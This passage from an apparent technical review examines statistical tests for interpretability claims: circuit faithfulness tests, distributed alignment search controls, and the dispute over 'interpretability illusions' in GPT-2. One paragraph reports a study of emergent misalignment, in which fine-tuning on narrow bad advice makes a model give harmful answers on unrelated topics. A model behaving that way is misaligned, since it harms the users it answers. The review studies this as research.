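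The harder problem is that Shi and colleagues assume the added paths are useless. In a trained model, a random path may carry information that the circuit lacks, especially if the circuit is incomplete, as the IOI circuit is. Removing an edge from such a path changes the score, so removing one of the circuit's own edges must produce a larger change for that edge to count as necessary. A necessary edge could then look unnecessary.

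Conversely, when the added edges have almost no effect, an edge with a tiny but slightly larger effect would count as necessary. This seems to have happened with the docstring circuit, since Shi and colleagues report that all its reference effects are approximately zero. They could remove a few of its edges without changing its faithfulness, even though their main results list the circuit as minimal.

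### Results of the strict tests

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracr-r and Tracr-p | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass in the main text |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A tick in the original table of these results must mean that the test retained the null hypothesis, although the caption gives the opposite meaning. In all three tests the null describes a good circuit, so if the caption were right, the compiled circuits would fail every test, which contradicts the text. The caption also conflicts with the appendix, where the induction circuit has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669 and the IOI circuit has a cross with 0.01. The version in the conference proceedings has the same caption.

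The paper is also inconsistent about whether the docstring circuit passes the minimality test. The main text says it does, but the appendix says that only the induction and Tracr circuits pass, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differ significantly from the reference edges. If both groups of edges have effects close to zero, small details of the calculation could change the result. I would treat the docstring result as unresolved.

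The compiled circuits are meant to show that the tests recognise a correct answer, but their three passes are weaker evidence of this than they seem. A compiled circuit performs identically to its model, so neither ever outperforms the other. Shi and colleagues note that the equivalence test cannot be applied in this case, and the pass follows from how the model was built. The independence pass is also nearly automatic, because a compiled model should solve its task without error, and a score that is the same on every prompt can't depend on anything.

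Minimality is therefore the only informative strict test of the compiled circuits. They meet its main assumption unusually well, because the edges outside a compiled circuit should contribute nothing to the computation. The result shows that the test can identify necessary edges when the added paths are useless. It is weaker evidence that the test works on trained models, where the added paths might not be useless.

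The induction circuit passed the minimality test, but it was found with ACDC, which deletes edges whose removal makes little difference and so selects for roughly the property this test measures. The test's 40 text sequences also came from Conmy and colleagues, who had found the circuit. If their search used the same sequences, new ones would have made a stronger test.

Edges can compensate for one another, so failing the minimality test does not alone show how many edges a circuit could lose. Shi and colleagues therefore removed edges cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest individual effects. They could remove about 50% of the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit without reducing faithfulness. The IOI circuit's faithfulness also rose and fell as they removed more edges, which they attribute to components such as the negative name movers.

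### Beating random circuits

In the sufficiency test, Shi and colleagues compare the circuits with random ones, which they build from random walks between input and output. They draw 100 random circuits at each chosen size.

Let F(M, C) be the average distance between the scores of the model M and the circuit C, so lower is better. For a candidate circuit C* and a random circuit Cʳ, the null hypothesis is

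H₀: P(F(M, C*) < F(M, Cʳ)) ≤ 0.9.

Because F is a distance, a circuit that overshoots the model's score gets no credit for it.

The statistic is the share of the 100 random circuits that the candidate beats. If the true probability of beating a random circuit were 0.9, the number of wins would follow a binomial distribution with 100 trials. The candidate would win at least 95 times with probability 0.058 and at least 96 times with probability 0.024, so it must beat at least 96 of the 100 to pass at the 0.05 level.

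By coincidence, the rank-based p-value from the first section has the same cut-off with 100 random circuits. If four of them do at least as well as the candidate, that p-value is (1 + 4)/101, or 0.0495. The cut-offs differ with more draws. With 1,000 random circuits, the rank test requires 951 wins, since the candidate must be in the top 5%. The binomial test requires only about 916, because more draws make it easier to show that the true share of random circuits the candidate beats is above 90%.

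With only 100 draws, circuits moderately better than the standard often fail the binomial test. A circuit that truly beats 95% of random circuits will pass just 44% of the time, while one that beats 99% will almost always pass. Unlike in the strict tests, passing here requires rejecting the null, so low power makes a circuit less likely to pass.

The IOI and greater-than circuits remain significantly more faithful than random circuits that contain 90% of the model's edges, which is nearly 30,000 edges in GPT-2 small. The docstring and induction circuits outperform random circuits that are 30% of the model's size. This is good evidence that none of the four is a typical random subnetwork.

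Ranking the circuits by these percentages would be a mistake, however. A random circuit with 90% of the edges is missing the other 10%, which could include essential ones. If a task needs m particular edges and the random circuit includes each independently with probability 0.9, it contains them all with probability 0.9 to the power m. This is about 8% for 24 edges and less than one in a billion for 200. (Random walks do not include edges independently, so these figures are only illustrative.) A large circuit can therefore beat large random circuits partly because they are unlikely to contain all of it.

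Shi and colleagues use the same idea as a further check. If a task depends on one circuit, a random circuit should match its faithfulness about as often as it contains the whole circuit. The two probabilities followed broadly similar curves as the random circuits grew. The match was closer for the induction circuit than for the docstring circuit, possibly because some random circuits do as well as the docstring circuit without containing it.

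Using random walks also affects how hard the test is, because they visit late components more often than early ones. If each step goes to a random later component, a walk through GPT-2 small visits the last MLP layer half the time and any given head in the first layer less than 1% of the time. The IOI circuit needs early heads to detect the repeated name, so small random circuits are at a disadvantage on this task.

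*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) partly addresses this problem by drawing random heads from the same layers as the circuit's heads. It also selects the circuit on one set of prompts and tests it on another. The result still depended on the ablation. When the other heads received activations from other prompts, the circuit scored −0.28 on one version of the task, compared with −0.65 for random heads and −0.69 for no heads. With a different replacement value, keeping random heads or no heads did at least as well as keeping the circuit.

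The choice of prompts is another source of uncertainty, which the binomial p-value does not include. The 100 random circuits show how much faithfulness varies between circuits, but each faithfulness score is an average over a limited number of prompts. *Same behavior, different mechanism* measures this problem directly by counting, for different numbers of prompts, how often researchers would claim that a set of heads clears a threshold when its true score is slightly too low. Repeating the sufficiency test on new prompts would be a simple check.

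### Knocking circuits out

In the partial necessity test, Shi and colleagues compare the damage from knocking out the candidate circuit with the damage from knocking out a random circuit of the same size. The null hypothesis is that knocking out the candidate does more damage than knocking out a random circuit at most 90% of the time. The binomial calculation is the same as before.

The tests use two reference distributions. When the random circuits come only from the candidate's complement, all four circuits pass. This shows that the candidate's edges matter more than the edges outside it, but this test is easy to pass. The random circuits can't contain any of the candidate's edges, so a candidate with a few essential edges and many useless ones should pass. The greater-than circuit passes even though half its edges are removable.

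Random circuits drawn from the whole model can overlap with the candidate. Induction, IOI and greater-than still pass when tested against them, but docstring fails. This may be because a random circuit in a small model is more likely to include some of the same important edges. In that case, a failure would not mean that the candidate is unimportant.

For IOI and greater-than, when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, knocking out the entire model unexpectedly did less damage than knocking out the candidate circuit alone. This did not happen when the replacement activations were zeros. With zeros, the candidate's advantage over random circuits shrank steadily as the random circuits grew, as expected.

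The IOI task suggests how knocking out a circuit can look more damaging than knocking out the whole model. Knocking out the whole model with corrupted activations gives the model's output on the corrupted prompt. That prompt mentions neither of the original names, so the logit difference between them should be near zero. Knocking out only the circuit mixes activations from two different prompts, which can push the model towards the wrong name. If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 0 after the whole-model knockout and −1 after the circuit knockout, then the circuit knockout changes it by 5 and the whole-model knockout by only 4, even though the whole-model knockout removes more information.

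Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout effects are not enough to judge a circuit, particularly with corrupted prompts. Later researchers still use matched knockouts, which can be informative when the contrast is large. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which examines how models represent whether something is alive, found that removing the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model, while removing other, non-overlapping sets of 20 edges did no comparable damage. Like the first of Shi and colleagues' two reference distributions, these comparison sets exclude the circuit's own edges, so the result shows that the top 20 matter as a group but not that each of them does.

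## Distributed alignment search on trained, untrained and mislabelled networks

A test against random circuits can show that a set of edges matters to the output, but not what information the edges carry. Many claims about circuits include both. Wang and colleagues, for instance, claim that the S-inhibition heads transmit the position of the repeated name, a variable in an algorithm. Distributed alignment search (DAS) tests such claims by learning a subspace of a network's activations that behaves like the variable. But the search might construct such a subspace even if the network hasn't learned the variable. Researchers have therefore run DAS on networks with random weights, trained it on wrong or arbitrary labels, and compared its subspaces with random ones.

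### Causal models and interchange interventions

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects (w, x, y, z), and the answer is True if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, while (A, B, C, C) is False. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

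V₁ = (w = x), V₂ = (y = z), output = (V₁ = V₂).

This is a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. A network could give the same answers another way, for example by storing the identity of the first object and making all the comparisons at the end. Accuracy can't distinguish these two methods, so the researcher has to intervene on the network.

With (A, A, B, B) as the base input and (A, B, C, D) as the source, the answer to both is True. An interchange intervention gives V₁ its value from the source, False, and leaves V₂ at its base value, True. The causal model now outputs False, which is not the answer to either input. To test the network, the researcher runs it on the source, stores the activations that supposedly hold V₁, and substitutes them while running it on the base. If the network also outputs False, the intervention is a hit. Interchange intervention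 accuracy (IIA) is the share of hits over many pairs of inputs. When the base and the source are the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the theory behind this score. Let τ translate the network's states into values of the causal model's variables. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every intervention i that τ can translate,

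τ(network's state on x under i) = causal model's state on τ(x) under τ(i).

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening on the causal model. Real networks rarely meet this condition exactly, and IIA measures how close they come.

### How the search works

Earlier methods assigned each variable to its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show with a tiny network why this can fail. The network computes "x₁ and x₂" from two hidden units, h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and outputs True if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), replacing the base's first variable with the source's should give True. Replacing h₁ instead gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs False. The network does implement the algorithm, but it spreads each variable across both hidden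 units, which are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and rotates back, h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is 0.08 and the output is True.

DAS learns the rotation:

1. Choose a site, such as one layer's activation vector at one token, and the number of dimensions k to assign to the variable. Let n be the length of the vector.
2. Start with an n × n orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths.
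3. Run the network on a base b and a source s, and multiply both activation vectors by R. Replace the first k coordinates of the base's rotated vector with those of the source, then rotate back.
4. Run the rest of the network from the new vector and compare its output with the one the causal model predicts. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the difference, with the network's weights frozen.
5. Repeat over many pairs, then compute IIA on pairs that the search has not seen.

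A second variable gets its own block of coordinates and can take its values from a second source. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, an extension of the method that also learns the number of dimensions.

For a single variable, the swap in step 3 can also be written as

h* = h(b) + P(h(s) − h(b)),

where h(b) and h(s) are the activation vectors and P projects onto the subspace spanned by the first k rows of R. Only the choice of subspace matters, but there are many to choose from. Specifying a 256-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space takes 256 × 512 = 131,072 free parameters. Geiger and colleagues searched subspaces of this size in the language model BERT with 10,000 to 24,000 training examples. Step 5 is therefore an important safeguard, yet their main tables report IIA on the training data, and the best of three runs.

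### Sites and edges

Like node patching, a DAS swap changes what every later component receives. A high IIA is evidence that the site carries the variable, but it doesn't show which attention head or MLP layer reads the variable from that site, so it can't establish an edge.

To test an edge from component A to component B, the researcher has to restrict the swap to that path. One way is to run the model on the base input with the subspace swapped in A's output, hold every other component between A and B at its base value, and record B's output. The researcher then runs the model on the base input again, setting only B's output to the recorded value. *Causal Abstraction* calls such nested operations recursive interchange interventions and treats path patching, the method behind the IOI circuit, as one of them.

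Maps of sites can still suggest where to look. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) ran DAS at every layer and several positions in the Pythia models. One task was to predict "any" after "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" and "some" when the sentence begins with "The". In the one-billion-parameter model, the negation had its effect at "that" in early layers, at "has" in middle layers and at "landed" in later ones. The information seems to move between these positions, but the map does not show which heads move it.

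### Fitting the wrong algorithm

Geiger and colleagues tested whether DAS would fit three causal models equally well, each of which solves the hierarchical equality task perfectly. In the first layer of small trained networks, the best IIA was 1.00 for the model with both equality variables and 0.99 for the model with only the first. It was 0.52, about chance, for the model that stores the identity of the first object. This is good evidence that DAS doesn't fit every algorithm that gives the right answers. The rotation also mattered, because the best alignment of the two-variable model with groups of individual neurons reached only 0.73.

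The contrast was much weaker in the second experiment, on BERT. The task, MoNLI, gives two sentences that differ in one word and asks whether the first implies the second. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", and negation reverses the direction of the implication. The causal model has one variable for whether a negation is present and one for whether the first word entails the second. This model reached an IIA of 1.00, but a causal model that stores only the identity of one of the words reached 0.96.

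Geiger and colleagues then searched inside the subspace for word entailment and found that it split almost perfectly into representations of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. They concluded that BERT stores the pair of words there, not the relation between them. A network can therefore have a perfect IIA for a relation it has not yet computed. The same search inside the equality subspace of the small networks gave an IIA of about 0.50, so those networks do seem to store the relation itself.

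Wu and colleagues compared four causal models of a price task in Alpaca, a version of the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The prompt asks for "yes" if an amount lies between two bounds and "no" otherwise.

| Causal model's intermediate variables | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
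| Whether it is above the lower bound and below the upper one | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the two bounds | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| The pair of bounds | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

The last column matters because the floor differs between causal models, depending on how often the swap should change the answer. Subtracting the floor leaves 0.36 to 0.40 for the two algorithms that Wu and colleagues accept and 0.10 to 0.12 for the two they reject. The 0.10 to 0.12 left for the rejected algorithms could come from the flexibility of the search, or from real variables in Alpaca that correlate with the rejected ones.

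### Networks with random weights

Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on randomly initialised networks that performed at chance on hierarchical equality. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but IIA rose as the hidden layer became orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a 2026 blog post, gives an IIA of 0.64 for a hidden layer of 4,096 units, 256 times as wide as the input.

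Geiger and colleagues concluded that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. This conclusion fits the small networks better than the wide ones, where DAS evidently could exploit some of the random structure. The objection does not affect their main result, because the trained networks had only 16 or 32 units per layer. It is more serious for language models such as Alpaca, whose activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions.

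Wu and colleagues ran the check at this scale on a randomly initialised LLaMA with seven billion parameters, which got almost nothing right on the price task. In its first layer, Boundless DAS reached between 0% and 69% IIA depending on the token. Always giving the most common answer would score 66%. At the tokens that scored near this level, the search had found a way to push the network towards "yes" or "no", but not a way to make its answers distinguish the two cases. The search could also push the network towards "dog" and "give".

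The more convincing evidence from this check comes from reusing the alignment. On the random network, IIA fell to 0% in every robustness test, and also in a second random network. In Alpaca, an alignment learned with bounds of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.94, and it scored 0.95 with new bounds of $2.51 and $5.51. An accidental alignment is unlikely to survive such changes. The evidence still has a gap, because Wu and colleagues describe only the random network's first layer, while Alpaca's boundary variables were clearest around the tenth.

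### Arbitrary labels

A control can also keep the trained network and change what the search has to fit. The idea comes from work on probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property such as part of speech from a network's activations. A powerful probe might learn the property itself instead of finding it in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so that a probe can only learn the tags by memorising them.

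On the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. The extra 0.1 points of accuracy on real parts of speech are therefore weak evidence about ELMo. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still presents selectivity as the way to separate what a representation encodes from what a probe can learn.

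Other researchers have questioned control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control, so the control may be a trivial task that doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, contrary to the paper's other evidence. The paper concluded that representations may already contain the information a control task needs, so a high control score may not come from the probe itself.

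Arora and colleagues adapted the idea to DAS. Their benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" to agree with an earlier name. The control keeps the two classes of sentence but replaces the answers with arbitrary words, so that the search must make the network output "dog" for one class and "give" for the other. They swap a single direction and score it by the log odds-ratio,

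log[ p(y_b)/p(y_s) × p*(y_s)/p*(y_b) ],

where y_b and y_s are the right answers for the base and the source, p is the model's probability on the base before the swap, and p* is the probability after it. Zero means no effect. They trained each method on 400 examples and scored it on 100 others. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control, and both are averages over layers and tasks, taking the best position in each layer.

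| Method | Effect, 14M model | Selectivity, 14M model | Effect, 6.9B model | Selectivity, 6.9B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 3.94 | 1.84 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 1.16 | 1.38 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class means | 1.04 | 1.24 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had by far the largest effect in every model. It was the most selective method only in models with up to 70 million parameters, and the probe was more selective from 160 million. Most of DAS's advantage in the larger models therefore comes from training on the model's outputs. Arora and colleagues also found that DAS had some effect in a newly initialised model.

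But the control is more demanding for DAS than for probes or differences between class means. A probe learns to separate two classes of sentence, and renaming the classes "dog" and "give" doesn't change its direction, or the direction between the class means. There is no particular reason for either direction to affect those two words, so subtracting the control lowers these methods' scores only a little. DAS learns a new direction for the new words. Its lower selectivity shows that it can connect information in the activations to an output the model would not normally give. The information about the class may still be real, and a large effect for "he" and "she" may still reflect how the model uses it, but the effect alone can't establish that.

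### Checks on BERT

Geiger and colleagues did not repeat their random-network check on BERT, but the post that reports the 0.64 figure includes one. Its author retrained BERT on MoNLI and searched for the two-variable causal model at layer 9, using 256 dimensions unless stated otherwise.

| Condition | IIA |
| --- | --- |
| Trained network, three seeds | 0.872, 0.892, 0.952 |
| Random weights, 64 dimensions | 0.360 |
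| Random weights, 128 dimensions | 0.385 |
| Random weights, 256 dimensions | 0.393 |
| Trained network, shuffled counterfactual labels | 0.507 |
| Trained network, two random binary variables | 0.503 |

The post's headline figure, 0.952, is from the best seed, while the mean is 0.905. Wu and colleagues report the best run in their own results because the goal is to find the best alignment available, and gradient descent can get stuck before reaching it. The controls should then get the same number of attempts, but the post gives one score for each. This hardly matters here, because even the worst trained run is 0.48 above the highest score with random weights.

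The post describes the random-weight scores as "well below chance", with chance at 0.50. This is suspicious, because a network that ignores its input has no reason to be wrong more often than right on balanced labels. The metric probably explains the low scores. The post reports a task F1 of 0.333 for the heavily randomised networks. F1 combines precision and recall for one class. A network that always gives the same answer on a balanced two-class task scores 0.667 for that class and 0 for the other, an average of 0.333. If the code also computed IIA as an average F1, such a network would score 0.333 on IIA, not 0.50. Answers that vary but are unrelated to the labels would average about 0.50, which fits the two mislabelled conditions.

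On this reading, the random networks scored 0.03 to 0.06 above their floor. The rise with more dimensions is probably noise, since another run with fully random weights in the same post scored 0.339. This reading still supports the conclusion that BERT's high IIA depends on learned weights, but it contradicts the claim that random networks do worse than chance.

The scores for shuffled labels and random variables are also less informative than they look, because no method, however flexible, can beat 0.50 on new pairs if the labels have no relation to the inputs. The training losses are more informative, at 680 for shuffled labels and 2,373 for random variables, compared with 77 for the correct causal model. This suggests that the search could not even memorise the wrong labels. The author acknowledges testing only obviously wrong causal models. A plausible alternative can score much closer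 to the correct model, as Geiger and colleagues' 0.96 for word identity shows.

In the last check, the author randomised the network cumulatively from the output down.

| Randomised so far | Task F1 | IIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Final classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Also layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| Also layer 10 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
| Also layer 9 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| Also layer 8 | 0.333 | 0.517 |
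| Also layer 7 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| Layer 6 and below, step by step | 0.333 | 0.328 to 0.416 |

The post counts this as a pass because IIA falls as more layers are randomised, and it does fall overall, though not at every step. But the fourth row raises a doubt about DAS. With the classifier and the top two layers random, the network can no longer do the task, yet IIA is 0.699. The activations at layer 9 are still intact, so the search presumably found directions in them that happened to drive the random layers above towards the predicted answers. This resembles the "dog" and "give" result. A moderately high IIA can mean that the site contains the right information even though the rest of the network doesn't use it for the task. The next section covers whether a swap can also activate normally dormant pathways, and how much non-linear maps add to the problem.

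All of this comes from one author's experiments with one model and one task, and the post has not been peer reviewed. It links to its code, so the metric should be easy to check.

### Random subspaces of equal rank

Another baseline keeps the network and labels but replaces the learned subspace with a random one. The random subspace must have the same number of dimensions, or rank, because the swap copies more of the source as the rank grows. On average, a random k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space contains k/n of a vector's squared length. A random swap therefore covers about a third of the squared distance between the base and the source when it uses 256 of BERT's 768 dimensions, but only about 0.02% when it uses one of Alpaca's 4,096. When k equals n, every rotation copies the whole vector, so learned and random subspaces give identical scores.

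This explains why random directions had almost no effect in Arora and colleagues' benchmark. At one site in Alpaca, replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered IIA from 0.83 to 0.53 for the causal model with two boundary checks. These results rule out that any subspace would work, but the search could still have created the effect, because the random subspaces were not trained.

A study of fine-tuning shows that equal rank also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) examined why training a language model on narrow bad advice makes it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Nadaf found a "persona" subspace without DAS, by comparing activations on identical text after prompts that described the speaker as reckless or as cautious. Projecting this subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning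 reduced harmful answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same rank left them at 27.5%.

The random control was a single draw, so by the formula in the first section the smallest possible p-value is 1/2. Nadaf's confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between subspaces. But more draws would probably have given similar results. The model's activations have 5,120 dimensions, so a random subspace of rank 4, for example, contains only about 0.08% of a typical vector's squared length, and nearly all such subspaces will be similarly unimportant.

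The greater weakness, which Nadaf acknowledges, is that the control did not match how much the model uses each subspace. The persona subspace may carry far more of the activations than a random one. If so, removing any other subspace that the model uses as much might also have had a large effect. A better control would draw random directions from among those along which the activations vary about as much as they do in the persona subspace. The concern is more serious because the projection also reduced the model's adherence to the narrow behaviour it was being trained on from 0.902 to zero. Answers became more coherent, so the projection did not simply break the model, but it may have blocked more than broad misalignment. Nadaf cautions that the adherence score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result and is not independent evidence.

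### A proposed reporting standard

*How to Report a Baseline*, a page from the Mechanistic Validity project, proposes that every published IIA score come with three comparisons: the mean, standard deviation and 95th percentile for 100 random unit vectors; the mean and standard deviation over three untrained networks with the same architecture; and the best published score for the same task and model.

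The untrained networks are the most useful baseline, provided the search is rerun on each one. Three are enough for a rough effect size but not for a significance test, since the smallest possible p-value is 1/4. The 100 random vectors allow a p-value as low as 1/101, but they are easier to beat. The page's justification for them is that random vectors can score surprisingly well because the alignment map has enough freedom to fit noise. But a fixed random direction can't be fitted to noise, and it had almost no effect in Arora and colleagues' tests. Single vectors are also the wrong comparison for a subspace with many dimensions. A published score is useful context but can't serve as a null, because it comes from a method selected for working well.

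So far this is only a proposal. The page gives the example of an MLP layer with an IIA of 0.48 on subject–verb agreement, and lists both the random-vector and untrained-network baselines as "not yet computed".

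## Whether alignment search can create the effect it reports

DAS picks a subspace because swapping it changes the output as the causal model predicts, but the swap might work through a pathway that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how swapping along a single learned direction can do this in GPT-2 small. Several DAS researchers replied that such cases are not illusions. A later dispute concerns alignment maps more flexible than the rotations DAS uses, because with no limit on the map, almost any algorithm can be aligned with almost any network.

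### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Suppose a component has only two activations, a and b, and later layers read only b. On every input in the data, b is 0, and a is +1 or −1 depending on some feature, such as which of two names comes first. The component tracks the feature but doesn't affect the answer.

Now swap the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, with (−1, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. Their projections onto v differ by √2, so the patched activation is

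(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

b has gone from 0 to 1, and the output changes with it. A swap in the opposite direction gives (0, −1). The output now changes with the feature, although the network never used a.

Makelov and colleagues call a the disconnected direction and b the dormant one. Neither direction has this effect alone. Swapping a gives (1, 0), which affects later layers in the same way as the base, and swapping b replaces 0 with 0. Swapping the whole vector also gives (1, 0), so a subspace can have an effect that the full component lacks, which is a useful warning sign.

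If v lies at an angle α to the disconnected direction, the swap moves b by cos α sin α times the difference in a. This product is largest at 45 degrees, where b moves by half the difference. Gradient descent will therefore tend towards an equal mixture of the two parts if nothing better is available.

### Why MLP layers are a likely place

An MLP layer expands its input into a longer hidden vector, applies a non-linear function and projects the result back down. In GPT-2 small, the hidden vector has 3,072 dimensions and the output has 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden space have no effect on the output. These directions span the nullspace of the down-projection, and the directions at right angles to them span its rowspace.

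Suppose an attention head writes a feature into the residual stream and a head several layers later reads it. Every MLP layer in between receives the feature, so its hidden activations will probably track it, partly in the nullspace of the layer's down-projection. The down-projection can also write in any direction of the residual stream, including the one the later head reads. The layer then contains both parts of an illusory direction, whether or not it contributes to the task. Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in most MLP layers between two communicating components.

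### The experiments on GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the IOI circuit, where the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send the position of the repeated name to the name movers in layers 9 and 10. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in that MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after it. They then swapped the activations' components along each direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, so a successful swap makes the model predict the wrong name. The test prompts used an unseen template with new names, objects and places.

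The main score is the fractional drop in the logit difference between the two names, 1 − (difference after the swap)/(difference before). A score of 0% means the swap has no effect, 100% means the two names have equal logits, and anything above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit.

| What they swapped | Drop in logit difference | IIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLP, whole hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
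| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, rowspace part of the learned direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, part of the learned direction that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP results follow the two-dimensional example. The learned direction has a sizeable effect, the whole activation has none in the intended direction, and removing the part of the learned direction that later layers can't read eliminates most of the effect. The residual stream behaves differently. Every direction there can be read by at least one later component, so the researchers removed the part that the three name movers can't read, which made little difference.

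They also had evidence for the residual direction that did not come from DAS or the IIA scores. They computed the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, and its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads were also the only heads whose output along the learned direction depended on the order of the names.

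The problem remained when the subspace had more dimensions. Swapping a 100-dimensional MLP subspace lowered the logit difference by 62%, but the drop fell to 17% when the researchers split each of its directions into nullspace and rowspace parts and swapped these as separate directions. The same treatment changed the residual-stream result only from 190% to 200%.

In the most telling control, Makelov and colleagues built an MLP with random weights, whose outputs had the same typical size as those of layer 8, and ran DAS on its hidden activations. They kept the real layer in place and added to its output only the change that the swap caused in the random MLP's output. The resulting direction reduced the logit difference even more than the one from the trained layer, so the effect is not evidence about what the trained layer learned.

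Makelov and colleagues also tested factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. DAS found directions in MLP layers that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and removing the nullspace part of these directions eliminated the effect. They connected this result to ROME, a method that edits a fact by slightly changing one MLP layer's weights. In layers 20 to 35, an intervention on a single direction closely approximated the ROME edit, and this intervention also depended on the nullspace. This could explain an earlier finding that ROME works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

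### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that a good explanation can fail the nullspace test. They use a toy network, introduced by Makelov and colleagues, that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), has both a nullspace part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a rowspace part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping in the third unit's source value gives the correct output of 5. In the reply's calculation, the rowspace part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

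That calculation leaves the rowspace part shorter than a unit vector, but Makelov and colleagues define the test as a swap of the subspace it spans, which requires a length of 1. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but it brings the output back to exactly 5. The test still fails in this network, because the supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also gives 5 after rescaling. The output depends on a single combination of the three units, so the two directions have the same rowspace part once rescaled. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can fail to separate good directions from bad ones, though for a different reason than the one they give. In GPT-2 the rowspace has 768 dimensions, so the test could tell them apart there.

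They also argue more broadly that the directions along which inputs make activations vary need not be orthogonal to the nullspace of later layers. A faithful representation will therefore usually have some component in that nullspace, so finding one proves little. The size of the loss when this component is removed is more informative, but there is no agreed threshold for when a loss becomes suspicious.

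Wu and colleagues also dispute that DAS found anything in the MLP. They read an IIA of 4.2% as a failed search because IIA in their earlier work on Alpaca stayed around 85% even on unfamiliar inputs. They add that the logit score can exaggerate a swap's effect. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the score is about 50%, even though the model's choice is unchanged. This is correct, but the model in the actual experiment clearly favored the right name. The average logit difference was about 3.3, so a 46.7% drop is roughly 1.5 logits on a typical prompt. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a change matters because several components in this circuit contribute to the answer, and three contributions of that size would reverse it. One of several components can therefore make a real contribution even when its IIA is near zero.

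The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger because the researchers trained and evaluated each direction on the same pair of facts. A search can pass this test by learning to return the source's answer, which would not show how the model stores facts in general. The IOI experiment avoids this problem by using separate test prompts.

### What remains in dispute

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues reran DAS on the IOI task, they got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP's hidden activations. Geiger, who led the work that introduced DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

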